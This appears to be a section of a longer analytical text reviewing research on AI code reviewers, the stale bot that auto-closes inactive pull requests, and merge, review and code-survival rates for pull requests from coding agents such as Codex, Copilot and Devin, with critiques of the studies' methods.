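Besides commenting on coverage and style, reviewers based on language models can suggest a different design, point out a possible bug in a calculation and write the code to fix it. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes the evidence on their effects on review quality and speed as mixed. Findings differ partly because researchers have different definitions of a good review.

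One measure is whether developers act on the comments. Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, collected 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers in 341 Python projects and checked whether anyone had marked each discussion as resolved.

| Reviewer | Comments | Marked resolved | Share of resolved comments about functional defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | 45,668 | 73% | 18% |
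| Cursor | 6,778 | 67% | 88% |
| OpenAI Codex | 2,267 | 55% | 89% |

Review comments from Cursor and Codex focus on defects far more often than those from human reviewers at Microsoft did, while Copilot's cover a wider range. This doesn't mean that Cursor and Codex find more bugs than people do, because a comment about a defect may be wrong, and another AI model sorted the comments into categories.

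A comment marked as resolved may also have led to no change, because anyone with the right access can mark it resolved just to clear the screen. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis in which developers addressed 60 percent of human comments and between 0.9 and 19.2 percent of AI comments. The projects and tools in that analysis may differ from those that Cynthia and colleagues studied, but the large gap between the two studies' results also suggests that developers often mark comments as resolved just to tidy up.

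Developers replied to only 1,056 of the 15,652 comments that remained unresolved. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 of these discussions. In 114 of them, the developer had accepted the comment without marking it as resolved. In 112, the developer had written the code that way on purpose, as when a team wanted the program to stop with an error instead of continuing with a missing value. In 67, the comment was wrong. For example, one AI reviewer flagged the removal of Java setup steps that had never existed. Because most of the unresolved comments got no reply, the true share of wrong comments could be much higher or lower.

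Comments were most likely to lead to a resolution if they included code that the developer could apply directly. Long and complex comments were less likely to. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) reports a similar result from a separate analysis of over 22,000 AI comments. This fits the complaints about older bots, as several people interviewed for *Don't Disturb Me* wanted shorter comments and feedback they could act on. The result could also be because AI reviewers offer code for the problems that are easy to fix in a line or two.

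AI reviewers now often comment on code that another AI wrote. Fatima, Nawaz and colleagues (2026), in *On the Footprints of Reviewer Bots' Feedback on Agentic Pull Requests*, examined 7,416 comments from 29 reviewer bots on 4,532 agentic pull requests. They used GPT-5.1 to sort the comments and rate them from 1 to 10, after checking its work against 200 comments that people had labeled. The comments averaged 8.7 for conciseness and about 7 for both clarity and relevance to the change. About 14 percent concerned bug fixes and 12 percent testing. More than half fell into a leftover category, mostly feedback on configuration.

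Pull requests with more bot comments took longer to merge, and their comments were less relevant on average. Both correlations were only about 0.2, so the number of comments accounts for roughly 4 percent of the variation in each, which is too little to support Fatima and colleagues' conclusion that it is the main cause of the delays. Large and difficult changes probably attract more comments and also take longer to review. Still, the lower relevance is what we would expect if a bot keeps commenting after it has made its useful points.

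Pull requests with more relevant comments were slightly less likely to be merged. Good reviewers should sometimes stop a merge. If an AI reviewer correctly points out that a change would delete customers' data, its comment is highly relevant and the maintainer should reject the change. Merge rates are therefore a poor measure of review quality, as they are of trust calibration.

The same problem affects Chowdhury and colleagues' comparison of agentic pull requests that had review comments but no formal approval or request for changes. Authors and maintainers merged 45 percent of the 281 that only AI had reviewed, and 68 percent of the 1,176 that only people had reviewed. The researchers take this as evidence that AI can't replace human reviewers. But people may not have reviewed some of the pull requests in the AI-only group because they had no interest in merging them, whatever the AI reviewer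 wrote.

Chowdhury and colleagues also blame noise. They searched the comments on 98 rejected pull requests for keywords about serious problems, such as crashes and security flaws, and counted every comment without one as noise. In 60 percent of these pull requests, fewer than a third of the comments contained a keyword. This method could count a comment about a serious bug, such as "this charges the customer twice", as noise. They also didn't score the comments on merged pull requests, which might have been just as noisy. The reviewer with the most rejected pull requests was GitHub's security scanner, which is closer to the older analysis bots than to an AI agent.

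The largest study so far, *From Human-Centric to Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026), examined how the review process changed across 1.02 million pull requests from 207 projects. These projects first used only human reviewers, then simple language-model reviewers, and finally AI agents that could search the project and run tools. In projects that moved quickly to agents, review time fell from 10.4 days per thousand changed lines to 5.9. In those that adopted AI gradually, it fell from 8.5 days to 6. Review time did not change significantly in projects that had relied heavily on the simpler reviewers.

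Zhong and colleagues found no matching improvement in quality, which they measured through warning signs such as very large changes, missing descriptions and long delays. Reviews involving AI had more of these signs than human-only ones. Most of the difference came from one sign, that the same reviewer handles at least half of an author's pull requests. It appeared in 16 percent of human-only reviews and 53 percent of those involving agents. A project that asks one AI agent to review everything will show this sign almost automatically, so the result is weak evidence of how well the agent reviews.

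Another sign was a lack of review, but the researchers counted an AI reviewer as a reviewer, so a pull request that no person had looked at could pass as reviewed. This makes the study a poor test of whether human scrutiny has fallen, although some of its other details suggest it has. When an agent started the review or several agents took part, the agents took over the inspection in 75 to 95 percent of cases. They posted a summary of the change, and a person then added one short comment.

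The older question about coverage bots is more serious here, because an AI agent can replace the whole inspection, while a coverage bot might only save a maintainer from writing "please add tests". *Level Up!* cites research by Alami and colleagues, who found that AI review tools weaken the shared accountability of peer review, partly because reviewing is no longer mutual. Unlike an AI reviewer, two colleagues who review each other's code have a reason to be careful, since either may later have to explain a bad approval to the other.

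In one case that Zhong and colleagues describe, an agent summarized a bug fix and a person replied, "I cannot reproduce the bug, but the change looks very reasonable to me." The project then merged the fix. If it turns out to be wrong, GitHub's record will show who merged it, but the agent may have been the only reviewer that inspected it in any detail.

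## Stale bot: automatic closing of inactive pull requests

A pull request can also end without any human or AI review. Many sit untouched for months because the contributor or the maintainer has stopped responding. Stale bot, which appeared in 2017, closes them automatically. It checks only how long ago somebody last updated the pull request, although GitHub (2018) described it as lifting "the burden of determining when work is not progressing".

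### Sixty days, a label and seven more days

A maintainer turns the bot on by adding a settings file to the repository. The original version acted through its own account, stale[bot]. Its developers have since retired it in favor of one that runs on GitHub Actions, with the same default waiting periods. GitHub's *Close Stale Issues and PRs* gives the current rule:

1. After 60 days without an update, the bot adds a "Stale" label and a warning comment.
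2. If anyone comments or changes the code, the bot removes the label and starts counting again.
3. If nobody does so within seven days, the bot closes the pull request.

Suppose a contributor opens a pull request to fix a leap-year bug. A reviewer asks for a test, and the contributor adds it on March 2 and notes that the code is ready for another look. The reviewer never answers. The bot adds its label on May 1 and closes the pull request on May 8. It would have done both on the same dates if the reviewer had asked for the test on March 2 and the contributor had ignored the request.

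The contributor can prevent this by commenting. If she writes on May 5 that she is still waiting, the bot removes the label, but it adds the label again on July 4 and closes the pull request on July 11 unless she comments again. She could keep the pull request open this way for years without a maintainer reading the code.

Maintainers can change both waiting periods, exempt drafts or pull requests with certain labels, or let the bot add its label but never close anything.

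### Twenty large projects, before and after

*Understanding the Helpfulness of Stale Bot for Pull-based Development* (Khatoonabadi, Costa and colleagues, 2023) followed 20 large open-source projects for a year before and a year after they adopted the bot. All of them had used it for at least 12 consecutive months, so the study leaves out projects that soon dropped it. It used the same kind of before-and-after model as the studies of Dependabot and code review bots, with no comparison group of projects that never adopted the bot.

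The projects' settings varied widely. Solana, a blockchain project, had only 27 open pull requests when it adopted the bot. It set the first waiting period to 15 days, and the bot closed about 30 percent of its open pull requests each month. Nixpkgs, a large collection of software packages, had 2,054 open pull requests, set the waiting period to 180 days and never let the bot close any. Across the 20 projects, the bot was more active where the waiting period was shorter, but the size of the backlog made no significant difference.

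The model estimated how far the projects departed from their earlier trends:

| Measure | Difference from the earlier trend |
|---|---|
| Pull requests closed without merging, first month | +15% |
| Pull requests closed without merging, first year | −10% |
| Pull requests merged, first year | −24% |
| Wait for a first review, merged pull requests | −21% |
| Time to close an unmerged pull request, twelfth month | −22% |
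| Commits in merged pull requests | −11% |
| Active contributors per month | −14% |

The jump in the first month comes from the bot closing old pull requests. Khatoonabadi and colleagues conclude that the bot can help with a backlog, but only nine of the 20 projects averaged fewer open pull requests over the following year than they had at adoption. Some of the other queues might have grown even longer without the bot, but maintainers shouldn't count on a lasting reduction.

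The faster first reviews are better evidence in the bot's favor than the shorter time to close pull requests, since closing them sooner is what the bot is designed to do. The researchers suspect that maintainers concentrated on pull requests they expected to merge and left the rest for the bot. Before adoption, contributors whose pull requests ended up closed had been waiting longer and longer for a first review, and this trend did not change significantly afterward.

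The study describes a considerable decrease in active contributors, but their number didn't necessarily fall. According to the model, it grew by about 2.6 percent a month before adoption and about 0.4 percent a month afterward. A project with 100 active contributors at adoption would have had about 137 a year later on the old trend and about 105 on the new one. The 14 percent is the average shortfall from the old trend over that year.

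Khatoonabadi and colleagues say they can't conclusively attribute these changes to the bot, but argue that most of the projects are unlikely to have made another major change in the same month. However, the model showed no sudden drop in contributors at adoption, only slower growth afterward, which could have a more gradual cause. Fast-growing projects often level off, and maintainers may install the bot just when they can no longer keep up with the growth. The leveling off would then appear in the model as an effect of the bot. This could also explain why merges fell below their earlier trend. The bot may well have discouraged some contributors, but the study can't show how many.

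Newcomers were the most exposed to the bot. In all 20 projects, contributors whose pull requests it labeled or closed had submitted fewer pull requests before than other contributors had. In 19 projects, maintainers had accepted a smaller share of their earlier work, and in 19 the gaps between responses were longer. In 14 projects, these pull requests had also gained more commits after submission than others had, so the contributors hadn't necessarily been lazy. But the study didn't separate new from experienced contributors when it measured the slowdown, so it doesn't show that newcomers were the ones who left.

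A later study, *Why Do Pull Requests Go Silent?* (Rahman, Akter and colleagues, 2026), covers 14,234 pull requests that the bot had marked as stale in 19 of the same 20 projects. Of the 7,042 contributors involved, about 40 percent later submitted another pull request to the same project. The share ranged from 21 percent in gRPC to 79 percent in Wikia's main repository. These figures are hard to interpret without the return rate for contributors whose pull requests went smoothly, since many people contribute to a project only once.

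### Authors who leave and reviewers who never answer

Closing an inactive pull request is easier to defend if the contributor has given up on it than if they are waiting for a review. *Are You Still Working on This?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2022) examined 321 abandoned pull requests and surveyed 710 developers about the findings. It identified 12 main reasons for abandonment, including maintainers who didn't respond and contributors who ran out of time.

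In *On Wasted Contributions*, Khatoonabadi, Costa and colleagues (2021) estimated how common each reason for abandoning a pull request was. They searched 265,325 pull requests from outside contributors to ten large projects for comments containing words such as "stale" or "no response", and found 4,450 pull requests that contributors had probably abandoned. They then read the discussions in a random sample of 354. Some had more than one reason, so the shares below add up to more than 100 percent.

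| Probable reason | Whose side | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty addressing maintainers' comments | Contributor | 45.8% |
| No review, or a very late one | Maintainer | 22.6% |
| Difficulty fixing CI failures | Contributor | 20.9% |
| Difficulty resolving merge problems | Contributor | 14.1% |
| No answer to the contributor's question | Maintainer | 9.3% |
| Approved, but nobody merged it | Maintainer | 6.5% |
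| Maintainers couldn't agree | Maintainer | 4.5% |

The two sides are harder to separate than the table suggests. Merge problems typically arise when a pull request waits so long that other people change the same code. One contributor was willing to keep updating a branch, but "not without some indication that it will eventually be merged." A contributor who gives up at that point is abandoning work that the maintainers had already neglected.

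In another case, the contributor addressed the reviewers' comments, but the maintainers didn't follow up. The pull request was closed, apparently by a bot, since the contributor wrote, "I guess it doesn't warn you after the first time." The contributor then promised to be "a little more proactive about getting input", even though the maintainers were the ones who hadn't responded.

To find out who needed to act next, Rahman, Akter and colleagues read 1,500 general discussions about stale pull requests and 1,452 sets of comments attached to particular lines of code.

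| Who needed to act next | General discussions | Comments on particular lines |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer or maintainer | 33% | 20% |
| Author | 20% | 21% |
| Both | 35% | 36% |
| Neither (for example, a technical or outside obstacle) | 12% | 22% |

The general discussions probably understate the reviewers' part. The "both" group includes the 17.8 percent of pull requests that had no conversation between author and reviewer. An author who has submitted finished code has nothing left to do until somebody reviews it. If every author in that 17.8 percent was in this position, about 51 percent of all the pull requests were waiting for a reviewer or maintainer.

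This seems to conflict with *On Wasted Contributions*, where contributors' difficulties were the most common reason. But that study selected pull requests whose authors had stopped responding, while Rahman, Akter and colleagues included every pull request the bot had marked. Stale bot's rule applies whether or not the author has stopped responding, so their results better represent the pull requests it affects. Judging by the general discussions, at least a third of these needed a maintainer's attention more than a warning to the author.

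### The case for closing automatically

Maintainers have more work than they can do, and many are volunteers. In *Enabling a stale issue bot on my GitHub repositories*, Geerling (2020) reports having more than 1,500 open issues across 194 repositories, which he looked after on nights and weekends. He first reviewed every queue monthly, then quarterly, and eventually only once or twice a year for his better-known projects. In 2016 the maintainers of DefinitelyTyped, a collection of type definitions for JavaScript libraries, declared "bankruptcy" and closed every unresolved pull request from before May of that year. A stale bot that gives contributors a warning and a week to reply is considerate by comparison.

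The bot's original developers at Probot, a framework for GitHub apps, also argued that leaving pull requests open is no kinder than closing them. They said an open pull request suggests that somebody may still look at it, and if nobody will, the contributor is better off knowing. In *Adding Stale Action to Our Repos*, the database company Dgraph gave the more practical reason that its developers could respond faster to active items when they had fewer to sort through. The faster first reviews in the 20-project study fit this, at least for pull requests that maintainers later merged.

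### The case against

Contributors object most when the bot closes work they have finished. *List of PRs wrongly close by stale bot*, a complaint to the Alpine Linux project, lists pull requests whose submitters had done what they needed to and were waiting for developers to review or merge them. The bot's warning sets a deadline for these contributors but not for the developers.

The best-known criticism is DeVault's *GitHub stale bot considered harmful* (2021). DeVault, who discloses that he worked for a competitor of GitHub, argues that a long list of open issues is nothing to be ashamed of, because users can add details and workarounds to an issue for years until someone writes a fix. This is a strong argument for leaving bug reports open, but a weaker one for pull requests, because the proposed code gets harder to merge as the project changes. But an old pull request may still contain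 most of a fix that someone else could finish. Li and colleagues found that most contributors were willing to take over abandoned work, while about two-thirds of the maintainers simply closed it.

One maintainer surveyed for *On Wasted Contributions* wanted projects to tell contributors clearly whether there was any interest in their work and what they needed to fix. The maintainer wrote that automated "closer-bots" "cannot solve this problem (or make it worse)." This also answers Probot's argument about honesty, because the bot tells contributors that nothing is happening but not whether a maintainer disliked the change or never opened it.

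### Closed without a decision

GitHub has no separate state for "abandoned", so a pull request that a maintainer studied and rejected has the same state as one that the bot closed after nobody read it. The timeline shows which account closed a pull request, but if it was the bot, the only reason may be inactivity. One project's *Stale bot FAQ* explains that the bot "does not determine whether an issue is valid or not."

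The original bot's default label, "wontfix", made this worse because maintainers normally use it when they have decided against a change. The current version uses the more accurate "Stale". It can also record a reason for closing an issue ("not planned" by default), but not a pull request.

By Bovens's definition, the person who added the settings file can be accountable for the rule, because other maintainers or contributors can ask why the limit is 15 days and not 180. But that person may never have seen a particular pull request, in which case they can't explain what was wrong with it. The bot's timer also runs the same way whether the contributor is a volunteer on vacation or a coding agent that has stopped responding.

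Instead of using a stale bot to control the queue, projects can limit how many pull requests each contributor has open. They can also keep the bot but have a person decide which pull requests it may close. In *Automatically marking stale PRs as such*, a discussion among developers of the web framework Django, one participant suggested having a person read the pull request and its history, write a summary and add the stale label. The bot would close the pull request only if nothing happened in the next 30 days. The contributor would then have an explanation and a named person to argue with.

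A settings file in Apache's *Close inactive issues and PRs* takes a similar approach with less work. The bot acts only on items labeled "waiting-for-feedback", marking them as stale after 30 days and closing them 60 days later. If maintainers use the label only when they need something from the contributor, the bot will ignore pull requests that are waiting for review. But somebody has to remove the label once the contributor replies, or the bot may eventually close the pull request while the contributor waits for an answer.

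## Pull requests from coding agents: who reviews, merges and abandons them

Most research on agentic pull requests relies on one dataset, *AIDev* (Li, Zhang and Hassan, 2026). It covers 932,791 pull requests that five agents (OpenAI Codex, GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Devin and Claude Code) submitted to 116,211 GitHub repositories. The data end on August 1, 2025, so they reflect agents far less capable than current ones. Codex accounts for 87 percent of the pull requests, although OpenAI released it only in mid-May.

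Researchers mostly use a subset of AIDev that covers 33,596 pull requests from 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars, because this subset also includes comments, reviews and commits. Codex submitted 65 percent of its pull requests.

### What AIDev counts and what it misses

Copilot and Devin open pull requests from their own bot accounts. Codex, Cursor and Claude Code use the account of the developer who launched them, so AIDev identifies their pull requests by other clues. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) reports that these include branch names that start with "codex/" or "cursor/" and a line in the description that credits Claude as a co-author. AIDev misses a pull request if the developer renamed the branch or deleted the line.

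The clues also don't show who wrote each line. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab checked 325 merged pull requests by hand and found the agent had made all the substantive changes in 67 percent. The agent and a person had both contributed in 22 percent, and a person had done all the substantive work in 6 percent. The rest were unclear.

AIDev also leaves out developers who have an agent commit code without a pull request. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, looked for agents' names in the commits of more than 180 million repositories. They found 7,102 repositories that had used Claude Code during the period AIDev covers, and AIDev had missed 79 percent of them. But their method found only 37 of the 84,704 repositories with Codex pull requests in AIDev. Projects often combine a pull request's commits into one when they merge it, which can remove the agent's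 name.

Studying pull requests and studying commits can also give different impressions of the same agent. Among Devin's contributions with a stated purpose, new features made up 45 percent of pull requests but 21 percent of commits, while bug fixes made up 27 percent of pull requests and 46 percent of commits. The commits came from later months and other projects, which may explain some of the difference. Still, someone who studied only pull requests could easily conclude that people use Devin mainly to build features.

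In more recent data, Khosravani and Mockus also found that in projects with at least one commit credited to AI, such commits rose from 1.6 percent of non-bot activity in December 2025 to 6.7 percent in March 2026, though the true share must be higher.

### Merge rates by agent and task

*Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) reports that projects had merged 71 percent of the pull requests in the smaller AIDev set.

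| Agent | Pull requests | All tasks | Documentation | Bug fixes | Performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 21,799 | 83% | 92% | 82% | 68% |
| Cursor | 1,541 | 65% | 74% | 68% | 46% |
| Claude Code | 459 | 59% | 75% | 57% | 67% (of only 3) |
| Devin | 4,827 | 54% | 71% | 43% | 35% |
| Copilot | 4,970 | 43% | 61% | 42% | 27% |

Every agent did better on documentation than on bug fixes. A mistake in documentation rarely breaks anything, and a maintainer can check a paragraph more quickly than a claim that the program runs 20 percent faster.

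The differences between agents are harder to interpret. Nachuma and Zibran (2026), in *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, note that 7 percent of the pull requests were still open when the data ended, and Copilot had an especially large share of these. The agents also open pull requests at different stages. A Codex user reviews the result before opening one, so a failed attempt may never appear on GitHub. Copilot's usual first commit, "Initial plan", suggests that it opens the pull request before it writes the code. If so, its failed attempts stay visible on GitHub.

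Overall, agents' pull requests were merged slightly less often than people's. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) left out open pull requests and found merge rates of 76.8 percent for agents and 82.8 percent for humans. This gap is much smaller than the one Wyrich and colleagues found between older bots and people (37 and 73 percent). But AIDev's human pull requests come from only 818 repositories, so the comparison between agents and humans doesn't control for differences between projects. The human rate also varies with the kind of work. It was 78.9 percent in *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026), which covered 199,343 human pull requests for code that sets up servers and networks.

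### Why comparisons between agents mislead

Suppose project A merges 90 percent of the pull requests it gets from any agent, and project B merges 40 percent. Codex sends 90 pull requests to A and 10 to B, while Copilot sends 10 to A and 90 to B. Codex ends up with a merge rate of 85 percent and Copilot with 45 percent, although both did equally well in each project.

Something like this could be happening in AIDev, because only 8 percent of the repositories in the smaller set received pull requests from more than one of the five agents. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, measured how much the project matters, using the time until someone or something merged or closed each pull request. In words, the model was:

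> log(1 + hours) = overall average + effects of known features, such as size + the repository's own offset + remaining variation

The offset shows how much faster or slower a repository is than its known features would predict. Russo then calculated the share of the unexplained variation that lies between repositories:

> share = variance of the offsets / (variance of the offsets + remaining variance)

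In 280 repositories with both agentic and human pull requests, differences between repositories accounted for 30 percent of the variance in log waiting time for agents' pull requests (1.09 / (1.09 + 2.53)) and 17 percent for people's (0.62 / (0.62 + 3.00)). In a repository one standard deviation slower than average, the typical wait of several hours was about 2.8 times as long for agents and 2.2 times as long for people. Rejection rates also varied more between repositories for agents' pull requests than for people's.

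Russo couldn't establish what caused the difference. The developer's role in the project explained little of it, and too few projects had a written AI policy to test whether policy explained it. Some of the difference may exist before review, because agentic pull requests also varied more in size between repositories.

A fair comparison would need several agents doing similar work in the same project. Until someone makes one on a large scale, the gap between Codex's 83 percent and Copilot's 43 percent is poor evidence that Codex writes better code.

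### Merged within a minute

*Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Dao, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) found that projects merged 28.3 percent of agentic pull requests within a minute. Codex accounts for about 98 percent of these instant merges. The rate was 42.9 percent for Codex, 2.9 percent for Claude Code, 1 percent for Devin and 0.1 percent for Copilot. The paper nonetheless describes agents in general as good at small, self-contained jobs and bad at responding to feedback.

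A minute is enough to read a corrected typo but little else, and the typical instant merge changed 68 lines. The developer may have read the code in Codex before opening the pull request, or may not have read it at all. *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025), the first paper on AIDev, likewise says it is unclear whether fast reviews reflect confidence, superficial attention or a lack of oversight.

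Pull requests written by people are also merged without visible review, but less often than those from agents. In the repositories where Russo compared the two, 9.6 percent of agentic pull requests and 2.9 percent of human ones were merged within two minutes with no recorded review or comment.

In the smaller AIDev set, only 24 percent of agentic pull requests had a formal review. Bots wrote some of those reviews, and Copilot's own review bot wrote 91 percent of the bot reviews on Copilot's pull requests. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) found review comments on 1,501 of 6,819 accepted pull requests, or 22 percent. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) cites a comparison in which people intervened in a smaller share of agentic pull requests than of human-written ones, though the typical pull request in both groups had no comments on particular lines.

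When people do review agents' code, the review can take longer. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8 percent more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. An average across all agentic pull requests would hide this extra work because it would include the thousands that nobody visibly reviewed.

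Nachuma and Zibran found that getting at least one review was the strongest predictor of whether a pull request was merged, after accounting for which agent wrote it and the size of the change. They suggest that reviewers choose pull requests that already look promising, so asking for more reviews wouldn't necessarily lead to more merges. In 32 of the 60 pull requests they read, a reviewer gave specific feedback and the agent made the requested changes. Projects merged 30 of those 32.

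In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026), each additional reviewer comment raised the odds of a merge by 2.7 percent for human pull requests and lowered them by 2.8 percent for agentic ones. People may be better than agents at resolving objections, or reviewers may comment most on the agentic pull requests with the most problems.

### Abandoned after feedback, or never reviewed

Dao and colleagues report that agents abandoned 3.8 percent of pull requests overall. By agent, the rate was 10 percent for Codex, 3.1 percent for Claude Code, 2.3 percent for Copilot and 0.9 percent for Devin.

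A pull request counted as abandoned if it received human feedback, got no new commit for more than 14 days, and was ultimately rejected. It is unclear what the percentages are shares of, because the paper applies the 3.8 percent to 2,364 pull requests with human feedback in one place and to rejected pull requests with human feedback in another. If 2,364 is the right base, only about 90 of more than 33,000 pull requests met the definition. The definition also excludes pull requests that were still open, so the true number of abandoned pull requests is probably higher.

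Dao and colleagues call this "ghosting" by the agent, but in many cases a person was probably responsible. Some agents couldn't respond to review comments at that time, according to Li, Zhang and Hassan. A developer therefore had to pass the feedback to the agent or make the changes, and if the developer lost interest, the feedback went unaddressed.

Reviewers neglected far more pull requests than this. Ehsani and colleagues sampled 600 rejected pull requests, of which 562 were still accessible, and looked for the main reason each was rejected.

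| Main reason | Pull requests | Share of 562 |
|---|---|---|
| No meaningful human interaction | 228 | 41% |
| Duplicate of other work | 142 | 25% |
| Failed tests or other automated checks | 99 | 18% |
| Incorrect or incomplete code | 34 | 6% |
| Unwanted feature | 24 | 4% |
| Other | 35 | 6% |

Ehsani and colleagues describe the largest group as abandoned by reviewers. Some were, but the group would also include pull requests that a Codex user closed without comment because the result was bad. In *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), 37 percent of 480 rejected performance pull requests, and half of those from Codex, were closed within 24 hours without a human comment.

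Devin also closes its own pull requests after seven days of inactivity. In a pull request to Cal.com, a scheduling service, it proposed storing the results of an availability lookup for an hour. Nobody commented, and Devin closed the pull request about nine days after opening it. Stale bot does much the same, but Devin's deadline is set by the contributor's software rather than the project's. Pull requests closed in either way count as rejections in the merge rate.

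A duplicate pull request isn't necessarily a failure, since a developer may try several solutions and keep one. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) found that 22 percent of unmerged bug fixes were closed because another pull request had solved the problem.

In a separate manual study, *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) examined 353 rejected pull requests and reached a similar conclusion about blame. The agent had clearly failed in 36 percent of them. Another 31 percent were rejected for workflow reasons, such as duplication or inactivity, and 33 percent had no visible reason. Merge rates therefore underestimate how often agents produce usable code.

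Merge rates can also overstate how well agents work without help. Peralta and colleagues found that in 15 percent of 364 merged pull requests, reviewers had asked the agent for changes or made changes themselves. Nearly all of these came from Copilot or Devin. Reviewers did neither in 165 of the 167 merged Codex pull requests.

### When one developer directs and reviews the agent

Raida and Hou (2026), in *Early Adoption of Agentic Coding Tools by GitHub Projects*, counted the people involved in 25,264 pull requests from Codex, Copilot and Claude Code. They report that a single developer both reviewed the work and committed code in 78.9 percent of them, though the count they give, 19,488, is 77.1 percent of the total. In another 9.8 percent, one person reviewed the work and only the agent committed code.

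Help Net Security's *Small teams are the heaviest users of AI coding agents* describes the typical developer as someone who "reads the agent's code, fixes what needs fixing, and merges it," but the data are better evidence that only one person was visibly involved than that this person read and corrected the code. Formal reviews and comments are too rare in AIDev for most of these developers to have left either, so some of the "reviewers" may have only pressed the merge button. And if Codex commits code under a developer's name, the method can count the agent's work as the developer's.

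Other data also suggest that developers often merge the work of agents they launched. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* found that the account that submitted the pull request also merged it in 77.5 percent of merged agentic cases and 57.6 percent of human ones. Most of the agentic cases must come from Codex, because Copilot and Devin submit from bot accounts. The developers are usually insiders, too. Russo found that owners or members of the project launched at least 44 percent of agentic pull requests, while people with no formal connection to it launched about 4 percent. (The person was unknown in a fifth of cases.)

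A second reviewer can catch mistakes in the instructions. Suppose a developer tells an agent to charge a late fee after 30 days, but the customers' contract says 60. The agent writes code and a test that both use 30 days, so the test passes and the developer sees what she asked for. A colleague who knows the contract might notice the error, but more tests written from the same instructions wouldn't catch it.

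Review also spreads knowledge of the code. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that approval by an agent is enough for most changes, acknowledges that this is one of the most commonly cited benefits of human review. Skipping human review loses more of this knowledge when an agent wrote the code, because a human author normally understands the code even if nobody else reads it. If a developer only skims an agent's work before merging it, the project may have no one who understands it.

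When the same developer chooses the task, launches the agent and merges the result, it is easy to identify who is accountable, easier than working out who stood behind Luc Esape. However, nobody asks the developer to justify the change before merging it. Other maintainers can ask later, but by then users may have been charged the wrong fee, and the developer may have left the project.

As with automatic updates, working alone is most reasonable when a mistake would be easy to notice and undo, and it also makes sense when the mistake would mainly affect the person who made it. Many projects have only one active maintainer, and requiring a second reviewer there would stop the work. Working alone is much harder to justify for a library that thousands of other projects install.

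Raida told Help Net Security that merge rates were nearly the same whether one person was involved (81.2 percent) or several (80.3 percent). Single developers mostly worked on features while groups mostly worked on fixes, so the similar rates don't show that a second person adds nothing.

### What happens after the merge

The evidence on merged agent code is limited. Researchers have measured how often projects revert, fix or rewrite it, but not how much harm its faults cause. Most of the studies follow pull requests from 2025.

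Reversions are the simplest measure. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) followed merged pull requests for 90 days and found that projects reverted Codex's about half as often as people's, and Devin's about 1.3 times as often as people's. Reversion rates for the other three agents showed no clear difference from the rate for people. Khosravani and Mockus found that projects reverted 1.1 percent of Claude Code's commits and 1.6 percent of human commits in the same projects. These results are mildly reassuring, but reversion counts leave out faults that developers repaired with a new change or haven't noticed.

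Agents' merged work is repaired more often than humans'. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) reports that a later pull request fixed a problem in the merged work within 30 days after 4.5 percent of agentic merges and 2.6 percent of human ones. Within the same repositories, the odds were 1.62 times as high for agents. Part of the difference may come from how quickly agents' pull requests are merged. Without review, a bug that could have been corrected with another commit in the same pull request needs a separate fix later.

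Khosravani and Mockus found the opposite pattern when they looked at the last commit to a file before a person fixed a bug in it. Claude Code had made that commit only a third as often as its share of the project's commits would predict. But they counted only bugs that people fixed, so if developers ask Claude to fix its own bugs, the measure misses those bugs and makes Claude's code look better.

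*Beyond Bug Fixes* (Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy, 2026) used automated analysis to look for new problems in 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents. It found mostly "code smells", patterns that make code harder to maintain, but also some severe bugs. The study compares agents only with one another, so it doesn't show whether people would have done better.

Several studies measure how long merged lines of code last before somebody changes or deletes them. *Will It Survive?* found that when every pull request counted equally, an agent's line was about 17 percent less likely to change at any given time than a human's line in the same repository (hazard ratio 0.83). When every line counted equally, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

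The weighting matters because a few pull requests are enormous. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab give the example of a project with 100 pull requests, one of which adds 10,000 lines that someone reformats a week later. The other 99 add ten lines each, and nobody changes them. The share of code changed is 91 percent if every line counts equally, but 1 percent if every pull request does.

The same researchers tested 88 combinations of such choices in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (2026). Code from the four agents that developers supervise more closely, most of it Copilot's, generally lasted longer than human code. The result for Devin depended on the method. In comparisons across repositories, its code seemed to change sooner in 15 of 22 analyses that treated every line as independent. Only three of those analyses still showed a significant difference after allowing for single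 commits that can change thousands of lines in the same repository.

The most recent data come from *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026), which followed code in 182 repositories from May 2025 to May 2026. Agents' lines were changed or deleted about as often as people's, but corrective changes to agents' lines, mostly bug fixes, were 49 percent more frequent. When Rahman, Begoug and Shihab repeated this analysis on AIDev, the result depended on how they classified the purpose of each commit. Such classifications are easy to get wrong. In their earlier study, a search for the security term "auth" also matched "Co-authored-by", the phrase agents use to credit themselves, which made agents' code appear to need far more preventive work.

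Code can last without being good. A line may survive for a year because it works, because nobody uses the feature it belongs to, or because nobody understands it well enough to change it.

People still do most of the later work on code written by agents. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* found this with every counting method it used, and it cites a study in which people did about 83 percent of the maintenance on files that AI had created. When an agent did change agent-written code, it was almost always the same agent that had written the code.

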